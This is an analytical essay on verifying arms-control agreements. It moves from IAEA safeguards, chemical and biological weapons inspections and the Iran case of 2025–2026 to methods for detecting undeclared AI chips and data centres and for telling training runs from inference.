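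On 12 June 2025 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully and promptly since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The board could make both findings without deciding whether Iran was building a bomb.

### How much missing material matters

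The agency measures missing material in "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Some critics think these amounts are several times what a skilled designer would need.

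The agency also has to find a diversion in time for governments to respond. Its traditional goal is to detect a missing significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for material in spent fuel, and a year for material that would need further enrichment. These deadlines roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts.

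South Africa's case shows how inspectors deal with an imperfect account. In 1993 the country announced that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and it gave the agency its production records and access to any relevant site. Inspectors recalculated the enrichment plant's output day by day. The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* reports that the inspectors' result was within 25 kg of the declaration, or about 5% of the declared highly enriched uranium.

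That margin was close to one significant quantity. To reduce it, inspectors would have had to measure 370 tons of waste uranium in some 600 cylinders. An error of only 0.01 percentage points in the waste's average U-235 content would amount to 37 kg of U-235. The agency decided the extra confidence was not worth the expense and tested samples instead. The samples confirmed that the waste contained substantially more U-235 than the official accounts recorded. This was reassuring because U-235 left in the waste had not been diverted to a hidden bomb.

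The same percentage error would matter far more in a country with a large arsenal. The American reactors at Hanford made about 76 tons of plutonium. Even the best technique for estimating past production from a reactor's graphite has an error of about 2%, which would leave 1.5 tons uncertain, or some 190 significant quantities.

Accounting also doesn't show where missing material is. The National Academies point out that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and that detectors pick up their radiation only within about 100 metres. The surest way to find a hidden store is through an informant.

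### What "no indication" means

For states with the Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can go beyond the declared material and conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It reaches this "broader conclusion" when it has resolved its questions and found no indication of undeclared material or activities. It did so for 70 states in 2017.

Pabian and colleagues explain that a finding of "no indication" of undeclared activities is an inductive conclusion. The agency has made some checks, found nothing, and judged that further checks would find nothing either. To know how reliable that judgement is, it would need to know how strong each indicator is, how well its tools detect the indicator, and how much of the country it has effectively searched. The extent of the search is especially hard to estimate because the state may be hiding evidence. Pabian and colleagues say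 that nobody yet knows how reliably open-source searches find undeclared activities, so "no indication" does not correspond to a particular probability.

Judging states as a whole also gives the agency more discretion than checking each declared plant against the same rules. From about 2012, Russia and other member states objected that the agency might treat similar countries differently for political reasons, or rely on intelligence from governments with an interest in the result. The agency replied in 2014 that the approach gave it no new legal powers and applied to every state. It said it would tailor inspections using objective factors, such as a state's nuclear industry and its cooperation with inspectors.

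Iran made a similar complaint in a note that the IAEA circulated, arguing that the agency should not rely on unverified open sources or foreign intelligence, and that the board had closed the question of Iran's past work in 2015. The board did close it that year, after Iran and the major powers agreed a nuclear deal. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, record that the agency's investigation then paused until 2018.

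The agency's own inspectors collected the uranium particles, which answers much of Iran's complaint. But foreign governments can influence where inspectors look. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named Turquzabad, one of the three sites, in 2018, before inspectors took samples there. Particles found after a tip from an interested party are still real. But because of such tips, the agency will probably find more violations in countries that powerful intelligence services watch closely, so finding none elsewhere is less reassuring.

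### Chemical and biological weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, which is a stronger right than any in the nuclear system. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment and limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it may not refuse the inspection.

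No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several governments have accused others of keeping undeclared chemical weapons. The accuser might have to reveal how it learned about the site. The inspected state can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country, and could use that time to move material. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would claim innocence and might request an inspection of the accuser in return. After the Salisbury poisonings in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to identify the nerve agent but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

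Under the decision rule, these drawbacks make a challenge inspection close to a formal accusation rather than a low-stakes request. Routine inspections of declared chemical plants avoid the problem because they require no accusation. The organisation has also sent special missions to investigate attacks in Syria, but those missions started from reports of use, which leaves victims, witnesses and contaminated soil, whereas a hidden stockpile may leave none of these.

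The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can call a consultative meeting or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia tried both routes, accusing the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Members at the meeting did not agree on a conclusion. In the Security Council, Russia and China voted for Russia's proposal to set up a commission, three members voted against, and ten abstained.

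The UN secretary-general can investigate reports that someone has used biological weapons, but not a suspicion that a state is making them. A government worried about the laboratories at Sergiyev Posad-6 can therefore publish its own judgement, but cannot ask a neutral body to inspect them.

### Three inspections or seven

The 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests showed that how much uncertainty a treaty can tolerate is partly a political choice. The United States and the Soviet Union could both detect explosions in the air from a distance, but instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. It had once asked for 20 inspections a year but had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or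 three.

To see what the difference was worth, suppose there were 30 unidentified tremors a year, some of which were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test. Their chance of catching at least one would be:

| Secret tests that year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 23% |
| Five | 43% | 76% |

If a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter, seven inspections would deter a single test but three would not. Either number would deter a series of five tests. So whether three inspections were enough depended on how much harm one secret test would do. Both sides already had large arsenals, so one test was unlikely to change the balance between them, but an American who distrusted Moscow might consider any undetected test intolerable.

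The chances of finding a violation would have depended partly on how large an area inspectors could search and who chose the site, so three thorough inspections could easily have been more useful than seven restricted ones. The Americans wanted to discuss these details, but the Soviet negotiators wanted to agree on the number of inspections first.

In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), the political scientist Nancy Gallagher treats arguments over how much verification is enough as largely political. In her account, people's answers depend on how they see the other side and how much they want the agreement. Some ask for strict inspection because they want a treaty they can trust, and others because they expect the other side to refuse.

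Khrushchev's behaviour supports this view. He told President Kennedy that he thought inspections were unnecessary but was offering two or three to help Kennedy get a treaty through the Senate. He also believed that American officials had told his negotiators that two or three would be enough, which the Americans denied. Kennedy needed the votes of 67 of the 100 senators, and many of them thought even seven inspections were too few.

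Better seismology also helped Kennedy lower the American demand for inspections by reducing the estimated number of Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for a test. It could not close the remaining gap between three and seven inspections, because it could not determine how much risk the Senate should accept or how much spying Moscow should fear.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground and required no inspections. The two superpowers then carried out more than 1,000 further tests, nearly all of them underground. Those tests were a consequence of failing to agree on how many inspections a complete ban would allow, and a decision rule that considers only the risk of cheating leaves that consequence out.

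### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, and outsiders knew a great deal about the country's uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched up to 60% U-235, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, the 440.9 kg contained about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

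Iran is the only country without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. Its power reactor at Bushehr uses fuel enriched to about 4.5%, and a bomb typically uses uranium enriched to about 90%. A government that wanted only electricity would have had little reason to make the 60% material. But Iran might have made it without having decided to build a bomb, either to keep that option open or to have something to give up in negotiations.

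American, Israeli and IAEA officials read Iran's intentions differently. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told senators that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability* (2025) reports that President Trump appeared to contradict her in June, though she said they agreed. Netanyahu said that Iran had begun taking steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a weapon within a year, or even a few months. The IAEA had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

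Some of this disagreement arose because the two governments were answering different questions. Iran could have been months away from a bomb without having decided to make one. But Netanyahu's claim about steps towards a weapon conflicted with the American assessment, and the Israeli government did not publish enough evidence for outsiders to check his claim. Israel had more to lose than the United States from failing to detect a weapons programme, so it might have acted at a lower probability even if the two governments had agreed on the evidence.

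Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, the day after the board's finding, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran suspended cooperation. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran formally ended that agreement on 20 November, when the board passed another resolution demanding information. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran's foreign minister said the resolution had disrupted cooperation, though Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement before then.

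Without inspectors, the agency relied mainly on satellites. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, reported that Grossi had seen no satellite evidence of renewed enrichment and thought that all the 60% uranium was still at the bombed sites. The lack of satellite evidence was only weak evidence that enrichment had not resumed, because a small centrifuge plant inside a mountain might not be visible from above. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought Iran could possibly rebuild its centrifuge programme at a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the war, but inspectors have never visited it and don't know exactly where it is.

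In February 2026 the agency told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where it had stored some of its 60% uranium. The vehicles might have been there to remove the uranium, repair the tunnels, or block the entrances against another attack. Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported on 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, that inspectors did not know the purpose of the work at the bombed sites.

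Trump told congressional leaders that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, TIME (2026) reported. Gabbard contradicted him in written testimony in March, stating that Iran had made no efforts to rebuild its enrichment capability since the 2025 strikes and that the entrances to its underground plants had been sealed with cement. In person she was less categorical, saying that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage to its nuclear infrastructure and still intended to rebuild its enrichment capability (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*). Even this version falls far short of a weapon within two weeks.

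When senators pressed Gabbard, she said that only the president could determine what counted as an imminent threat, and she repeated this in the House the next day, ABC News reported. How much risk justifies a strike is a political decision, but how close Iran was to a weapon is an intelligence question. CIA director John Ratcliffe did call Iran an "immediate threat", according to ABC News (2026), but he based this partly on its missile buildup, which would not show that it was close to a nuclear weapon.

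The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes the IAEA board's vote on 9 September 2026 to refer Iran to the Security Council, which passed 23 to 3 with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Council. Iran's ambassador said safe access to the bombed sites was impossible, and its president said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. A state that expects more bombing has an innocent reason to hide where its uranium is, so Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons programme than it would be in peacetime.

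In November 2026 the agency still could not locate the 440.9 kg or about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors had visited Bushehr in September but no other Iranian site. The agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, which is different from finding that it had.

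Finding no evidence of diversion is much less reassuring after inspectors lose access. If the starting probability that Iran is diverting uranium for a bomb is 10%, and inspectors with regular access would detect diversion 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If satellites and secret sources would detect it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 7%. If two wars have made Iran want a bomb more, so that the starting probability is 20%, finding nothing with the same 30% detection rate leaves it at about 15%.

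With the invented costs used earlier, 15% is well above the threshold for an inspection and far below the one for a strike. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Grossi again called for "gradual, technical steps" to let inspectors return. Inspectors would learn far more from entering the Isfahan tunnels and counting the uranium containers there than from another year of satellite pictures of the entrances.

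## Finding undeclared AI chips and data centres

When inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium, they still knew to within a few kilograms how much there had been. Nobody keeps a comparable account of the world's AI chips. A government that suspected a rival of secretly training AI models could search for the buildings that house the chips, or count the chips and try to trace any that were missing. Because no covert AI project has been confirmed, researchers have practised on data centres whose owners were not hiding them and on chips smuggled for profit.

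### What a data centre shows from outside

A large data centre needs a large power supply and, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, a lot of cooling equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how such a site appears in satellite images at 50 cm resolution. The main hall is usually the biggest building in the area and has a flat, pale roof. An analyst can expect to see a substation nearby, along with rows of backup generators and either cooling towers with large fans on top or smaller, box-shaped chillers. Some sites also have their own gas turbines, which have round exhaust stacks.

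Plenty of innocent places share these features:

| What an observer notices | Where else it appears |
|---|---|
| Very large hall with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses, though these usually have loading bays and lorries around the edges |
| Substation | Factories and housing estates; one beside a data centre may serve the neighbours |
| Rows of backup generators | Hospitals |
| Cooling towers or chillers | Chemical plants, power stations, cold stores |
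| Heat from roofs and walls | Most heavy industry |
| Bulk orders for servers and transformers | Banks, telephone companies, electricity companies |
| Full car parks | Almost any workplace |

An analyst who sees the hall, the generators and the cooling equipment together can rule out most of these. But a data centre that runs a bank's accounts also has all three, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that more than 80% of the electricity data centres use is for non-AI work. The combination is therefore strong evidence of a data centre but very weak evidence that it is used for AI. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but according to *Mechanisms*, a state could probably hide the difference fairly easily.

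The absence of visible power or cooling equipment is only weak evidence that a site is not a data centre. A data centre may draw its power from a plant many kilometres away. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, and in hot countries the substation may be too. A smaller data centre can fit inside an existing office or factory.

Analysts learn most while a site is under construction. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show how many rows of equipment the owner plans to install. After that, the outside changes little, and cars in the car park show only that people are on site. Thermal images may eventually help show whether a finished site is running. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can record heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, but the Federation of American Scientists lists this use of thermal imaging as a subject for future research.

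Images already work well for checking what an owner claims about a known site. In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre in Ajman, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company also moved its target from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026.

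Unannounced sites are much harder to find. The federation warns that even the largest data centres may look too generic for an analyst to identify without already knowing where they are.

### Estimating capacity from cooling and power

Once analysts have found a site, they can try to estimate how many chips it could run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts the cooling units in satellite images and estimates how much heat they could remove. Nearly all the electricity a site uses becomes heat, so this gives a rough figure for its power. Analysts can then divide that figure by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. TechSpot reports that Epoch also used land-use maps and permits for gas turbines. Epoch put Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at about 691 MW.

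The federation compares the method's estimate with a published figure for one site, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The cooling equipment implied a capacity of about 200 to 500 MW, and the published expected capacity was 300 MW. The estimate therefore ranges from a third below the published figure to two-thirds above it. According to *Mechanisms*, 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 MW, so the 300 MW between the two ends of the range would run 250,000 of them. One site is too few to establish how large the error usually is. Part of the error comes from things a satellite can't record, such as fan speed, and some Amazon data centres may not have clearly visible cooling equipment.

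The substations at Colossus gave a better estimate, helped by a satellite image from the local utility that labelled one substation 8 MW and a planned one 150 MW. A third substation was about the same size as the planned one, so an analyst could infer another 150 MW. The utility later confirmed a total of 300 MW. Without the labels, the third substation's size would have been much less informative.

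Aerial photographs from April 2025 also revealed something xAI had not announced, that it had 35 gas turbines at the site but permits for 15. But the photographs were taken from an aeroplane flown over the site for the purpose, which a foreign government could not do without permission. An analyst could also have counted the turbines in satellite images, but would still have needed the permits to know that there were too many.

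Those permits and utility records are public because xAI was building in the United States. A state hiding a data centre would publish nothing or a false description. Even in the United States, 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that many sites below 100 MW could add up to significant compute. Epoch also says that even a perfect analysis of a data centre building may not reveal who uses it, because AI companies rent capacity from other firms, sometimes under secret arrangements.

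### Counting the chips instead

Chip accounting avoids the need to recognise a building. It resembles the material balance that UN inspectors drew up for Iraq's growth medium:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located − chips known to be scrapped

Suppose records show that factories have produced 10 million chips and that none has been scrapped, while inspectors estimate that 9.8 million are in known data centres. The shortfall is 200,000 chips, enough for a very large secret training run. But if the comparison has a standard error of 3%, or 300,000 chips, counting errors alone would produce an apparent shortfall at least this large about a quarter of the time, even with no chips missing. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missing chips runs from zero to nearly 800,000.

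Assuming normally distributed errors, this shortfall is only 1.25 times as likely if a state is hiding 200,000 chips as it is if nobody is hiding any. By Bayes' rule, it would raise a prior of 10% to 12%. If inspectors could reduce the standard error to 1%, the same shortfall would be about 7.4 times as likely if the chips were hidden, and would raise the prior to 45%. At the higher standard error, even a perfectly balanced account would lower the 10% prior only to about 8%, because a chance error could have covered the gap.

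The 3% has to include errors in both totals. If the production figure and the count of located chips have independent standard errors of 300,000 each, the standard error of the difference between them is about 424,000.

Some innocent causes of a shortfall are systematic, so they do not average out. Chips may be in transit, discarded, or in a warehouse until a building gets power. If 2% of the 10 million were awaiting installation during the inspectors' count, that alone would explain all 200,000 missing chips. An inspector should therefore work out how many chips would normally be missing before treating any as suspicious.

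According to Bloomberg, the Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A few broken chips can't explain a shortfall of about 50,000. Some of the processors may have gone to China, but the figures don't show where they went, and nobody has proved the suspicion in court.

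### Chips smuggled to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public attempt to estimate how many AI chips are missing from official accounts, includes the Megaspeed chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. The paper estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes data centres that Chinese customers rent outside China, which American rules generally allow.

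Epoch estimated this figure in two ways, from the number of chips diverted from legal trade and from the number resold. Each smuggled chip has to be diverted and then sold or passed to a user in China, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

To estimate diversion, Epoch began with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, Megaspeed and Supermicro. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. Prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived, but other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the servers did, so Epoch uses a range from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. Its range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

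Epoch then adjusted for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about 25% of smuggling had been detected, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest detection rates of 25% and 33%. The assumed rate is higher than for some other kinds of smuggling because catching a repeat offender can also expose earlier shipments. The estimated total depends heavily on this rate. If a hypothetical 130,000 H100-equivalents remained after discounts for false or exaggerated allegations, a 25% detection rate would imply a total of 520,000, a 10% rate 1.3 million, and an 80% rate about 160,000. Epoch's page gives the 90% interval for the rate as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

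Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sold in a year. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 vendors in 2024. Epoch used a range of 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. For yearly sales per vendor, it used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips, and higher for the months in 2025 when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Epoch then scaled up the total, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors a journalist could find.

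A Monte Carlo simulation drew a random value for each uncertain quantity many times over, which turned these ranges into a distribution of totals:

| Route | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined interval is narrower than the other two because Epoch averaged the draws from both routes, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging cancels errors only if the errors in the two estimates differ, and these estimates share some evidence. Five cases appear in both lists, and some of the servers that reporters found on sale in China may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. The lower bound of 290,000 may therefore be a little too high. Epoch says the total almost certainly exceeds 300,000, which is a stronger claim than its interval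 supports.

Earlier estimates point in the same direction, but they add less support than they seem to because the estimates are not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch took parts of its resale model from the same think tank. Epoch's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's, though it counts only 23% more chips. Most of the difference comes from Epoch's belief that smugglers moved more of the newest and fastest models.

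None of this shows that anyone in China is running a covert AI project. Selling these chips is legal there, vendors advertise them, and one broker described a $120 million order for a maker of electrical appliances. The smuggling does show that large numbers of chips can go missing when sellers' records list the first customer rather than the final user. Epoch's median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, so it would have been hard to tell from a worldwide count with a standard error of 3% that any chips were missing.

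### Tracking chips or searching for sites

*Mechanisms* nevertheless recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, and gives three arguments.

One concern is that a search for undeclared data centres would miss too many of them. States could spread a prohibited training run over many sites, and a site with 5,000 H100s needs only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Such a site would not stand out, since roughly 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW in 2023. The computation that AI chips deliver per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, the computing power that needs 6 MW today would need less than 1 MW in four years.

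Chips are also closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. If a treaty required states to open every medium-sized data centre, inspectors would still have to look for AI chips inside, and they would spend most of their time in buildings that had none, some of which might hold a government's classified networks.

Finally, fewer than 20 factories make the processors that AI chips need, and only a few companies can run such factories. Monitors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it from there, whereas nobody can watch every place a state might put up a building.

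Inspectors could then visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. Alternatively, a trusted server could check each chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 km away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot speed it up. This works only if the chip protects the secret key that identifies it, because someone who extracted the key could answer from another place.

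The supply argument is strong for chips not yet made. It is weaker for the millions already sold, because monitors would have to trace them using the kind of sales records that the smugglers got around. *Mechanisms* recommends monitoring both chips and data-centre construction, and relying more on chips when the other side is a determined state.

Another good reason to use both chip records and satellite searches is that a state that evades one may still be caught by the other. Chip records fail when someone falsifies a sale, while satellite searches fail when a building looks ordinary. Suppose a satellite image shows a new building that might be a data centre, in a region with no large recorded sales of chips. The image alone would be weak evidence, but if customs data then showed that a missing consignment of chips had been shipped to a nearby town, the two together would justify a request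 to visit.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for hidden compute as one of four tasks in a verification scheme. A verifier would have to show that nobody has a secret AI data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules. They limit the problem to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Their scheme uses satellite images and open-source information only as less robust supplements.

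"Verifying International Agreements on AI" proposes six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. These need relatively little preparation and can reveal a site that inspectors have no reason to visit. Two of the other layers use devices attached to chips, which can't measure what an undeclared chip is doing until somebody finds the chip.

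How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each of 500 people had a 0.5% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be 92%. With 50 people it would be 22%. In practice a government would choose loyal people and watch them, so both figures are probably too high. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the three personnel layers are. Other countries may also have no way to check intelligence reports.

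### How much could a state hide?

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives the most specific estimate of what such measures would miss. It recommends a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China locate nearly all AI chips and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. In a supplement on covert projects, the group estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

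This estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently and that China runs its diversion competently, beginning a year before the deal starts. It describes the hidden compute at the start of the deal, not what could survive years of searching. The group says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

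Several other figures have circulated in discussions of the plan. They are easier to compare if they all refer to the 200 million H100-equivalents that the scenario expects to exist worldwide at the start of 2029:

| Figure | Share of world compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement's 80% interval | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
| Median for a covert project, before allowing for detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
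| Covert project in the scenario's story | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Scott Alexander's summary | 1.5% | 3 million |

The median and the figure in the story both lie inside the published interval. Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 1.5% unlocated, slightly above the top of the interval, which suggests he rounded up the worst case.

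He then says the United States could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of *China's* chips, which is a much stronger claim. If Epoch's median is right, China had about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a hidden 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 15% of China's.

Counting total chips is too imprecise to detect so small a remainder. A standard error of 3% on 200 million H100-equivalents is 6 million, four times the size of the median covert project. The error would have to be below 0.4% for a gap of 1.5 million to stand out by two standard errors. The plan therefore relies on tracing chips individually or by shipment. Alexander explains that most chips are in data centres too big to hide and that customer records from Nvidia and its manufacturers would lead to the rest.

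Smuggling so far has been worse than Plan A assumes. Epoch's interval for smuggled compute corresponds to between 1.3% and 7.3% of the world total at the end of 2025, almost entirely above the AI Futures Project's range of 0.1–1.4%. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because Epoch includes shipments that investigators have already discovered, and export controls were much looser than they would be under Plan A. World compute should also grow so much that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents would be only 0.3% of the scenario's total. But that is still more than the scenario's covert project has, even before China diverts any new chips. The top half of the AI Futures Project's range therefore seems more plausible than the bottom, unless the United States first finds most of the chips already smuggled.

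### What the hidden chips could do

Whether 1% matters is also disputed. According to Alexander, the group calculated that a covert project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. One reason is that the declared projects would have far more compute. Plan A lets them keep adding chips but restrains the search for better algorithms, because discoveries, unlike chips in a monitored building, can leak to a covert project.

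In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that somebody will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and that controlling large data centres would then no longer protect anyone. *Mechanisms* cites an estimate that training became about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for five years, 500,000 chips could do what more than 120 million could have done at the start. The plan's supporters answered that the plan would slow such progress through regulation. One of them also claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute, which would make it less useful to a small project. If he is right, the hidden chips are a manageable risk for years, but nobody in the discussion gave evidence for the figure.

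Other readers thought the plan exaggerates the danger. One thought that most AI chips fail after about five years, so a project that couldn't replace them would shrink. He also put the chance that spies would discover a covert project at over 70%. If that were right, and spies had reported nothing, someone who had put the chance of a covert project at 10% should lower it to about 3%. But the 70% estimate is one person's guess about a world whose governments had already agreed to dismantle the chip industry.

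A reply to him pointed out that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be more valuable in that world than under Plan A, because nobody else would have many. A treaty that cuts the declared stock therefore also has to leave fewer chips unaccounted for.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A describes in detail how governments would make compute visible but includes no decision procedures. Chip accounting would need such a procedure, because an inspectorate will always have some chips it can't find. The parties could agree in advance on a shortfall that would prompt questions and a larger one that would prompt an inspection, so neither side has to set a threshold during a crisis.

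They would still have to choose a prior. The same readers disagreed about whether a state would try to cheat. One thought that governments frightened enough to sign such a deal would also be too frightened to build a dangerous AI in secret. Another replied that each government could always gain by secretly building a system somewhat more powerful than the deal allowed. Neither could cite a base rate, because no covert AI project had been confirmed, and data from nuclear programmes or chip smuggling would measure something else.

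The choice matters as much here as it did for nuclear programmes, and the likelihood ratios are uncertain too. Nobody has measured how often a real covert project would leave a noticeable shortfall of chips, or how it would look in satellite images. The tests at Ajman and Memphis used sites whose owners had announced what they were building and where.

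## Telling what a known data centre is used for

An inspector who knows where a data centre is and how many chips it holds still has to work out what the chips are used for. They may be used to run finished models for paying customers, for research that an agreement allows (which can include small training runs), for military work, or for a training run that the agreement prohibits. Several of these can be true at once, because operators often rent chips in one building to different customers.

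Each explanation leads an inspector to expect slightly different evidence:

| Evidence | Commercial service | Permitted research | Military work | Prohibited training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power use | Often follows customers' working hours | Uneven, from many shorter jobs | Depends on the work | High for weeks, with sudden dips |
| Traffic with the outside | Constant requests and replies | Light | Light, or on separate military lines | Light |
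| Links between chips | Fast within small groups | Varies | Varies | Fast across thousands of chips |
| Operating records | Many short requests to the same models | Many different jobs | Probably secret | One long job that keeps changing a model |

These are typical patterns with many exceptions, and most of this evidence is available only to someone with access to the site.

### Training and inference

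An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training adjusts the weights in many steps. In a large training run, thousands of chips each do part of a step, exchange results, and start the next step together. Inference uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. One request usually needs only a small group of chips, and different groups start and stop at different times.

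A site that trains models draws power differently from one that answers customers' questions. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, tens of thousands of chips could pause or resume at the same moment, and the site's power use could suddenly rise or fall by tens of megawatts. Power use at a site that answers customers' questions usually changes over hours, as people start and stop work.

Neither pattern is reliable. Sudden jumps in power use strain the electricity grid, so operators have begun to smooth them out with batteries or by running pointless calculations on idle chips. Honest companies have as much reason to do this as dishonest ones. A company that serves customers by day can also sell cheap processing overnight, which makes its power use look steady. A satellite that passes a few times a day could not record jumps lasting seconds, so the readings would have to come from the electricity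 company or a meter on the site.

Fast links across a whole cluster are weak evidence of training, because owners buy them so that the cluster can be used for either training or inference. A lack of fast links is better evidence against a large training run, although distributed training has made it less conclusive. Finding the best training chips is also weak evidence of training, because they are good at inference too, but a hall full of chips that can only do inference would be evidence against training.

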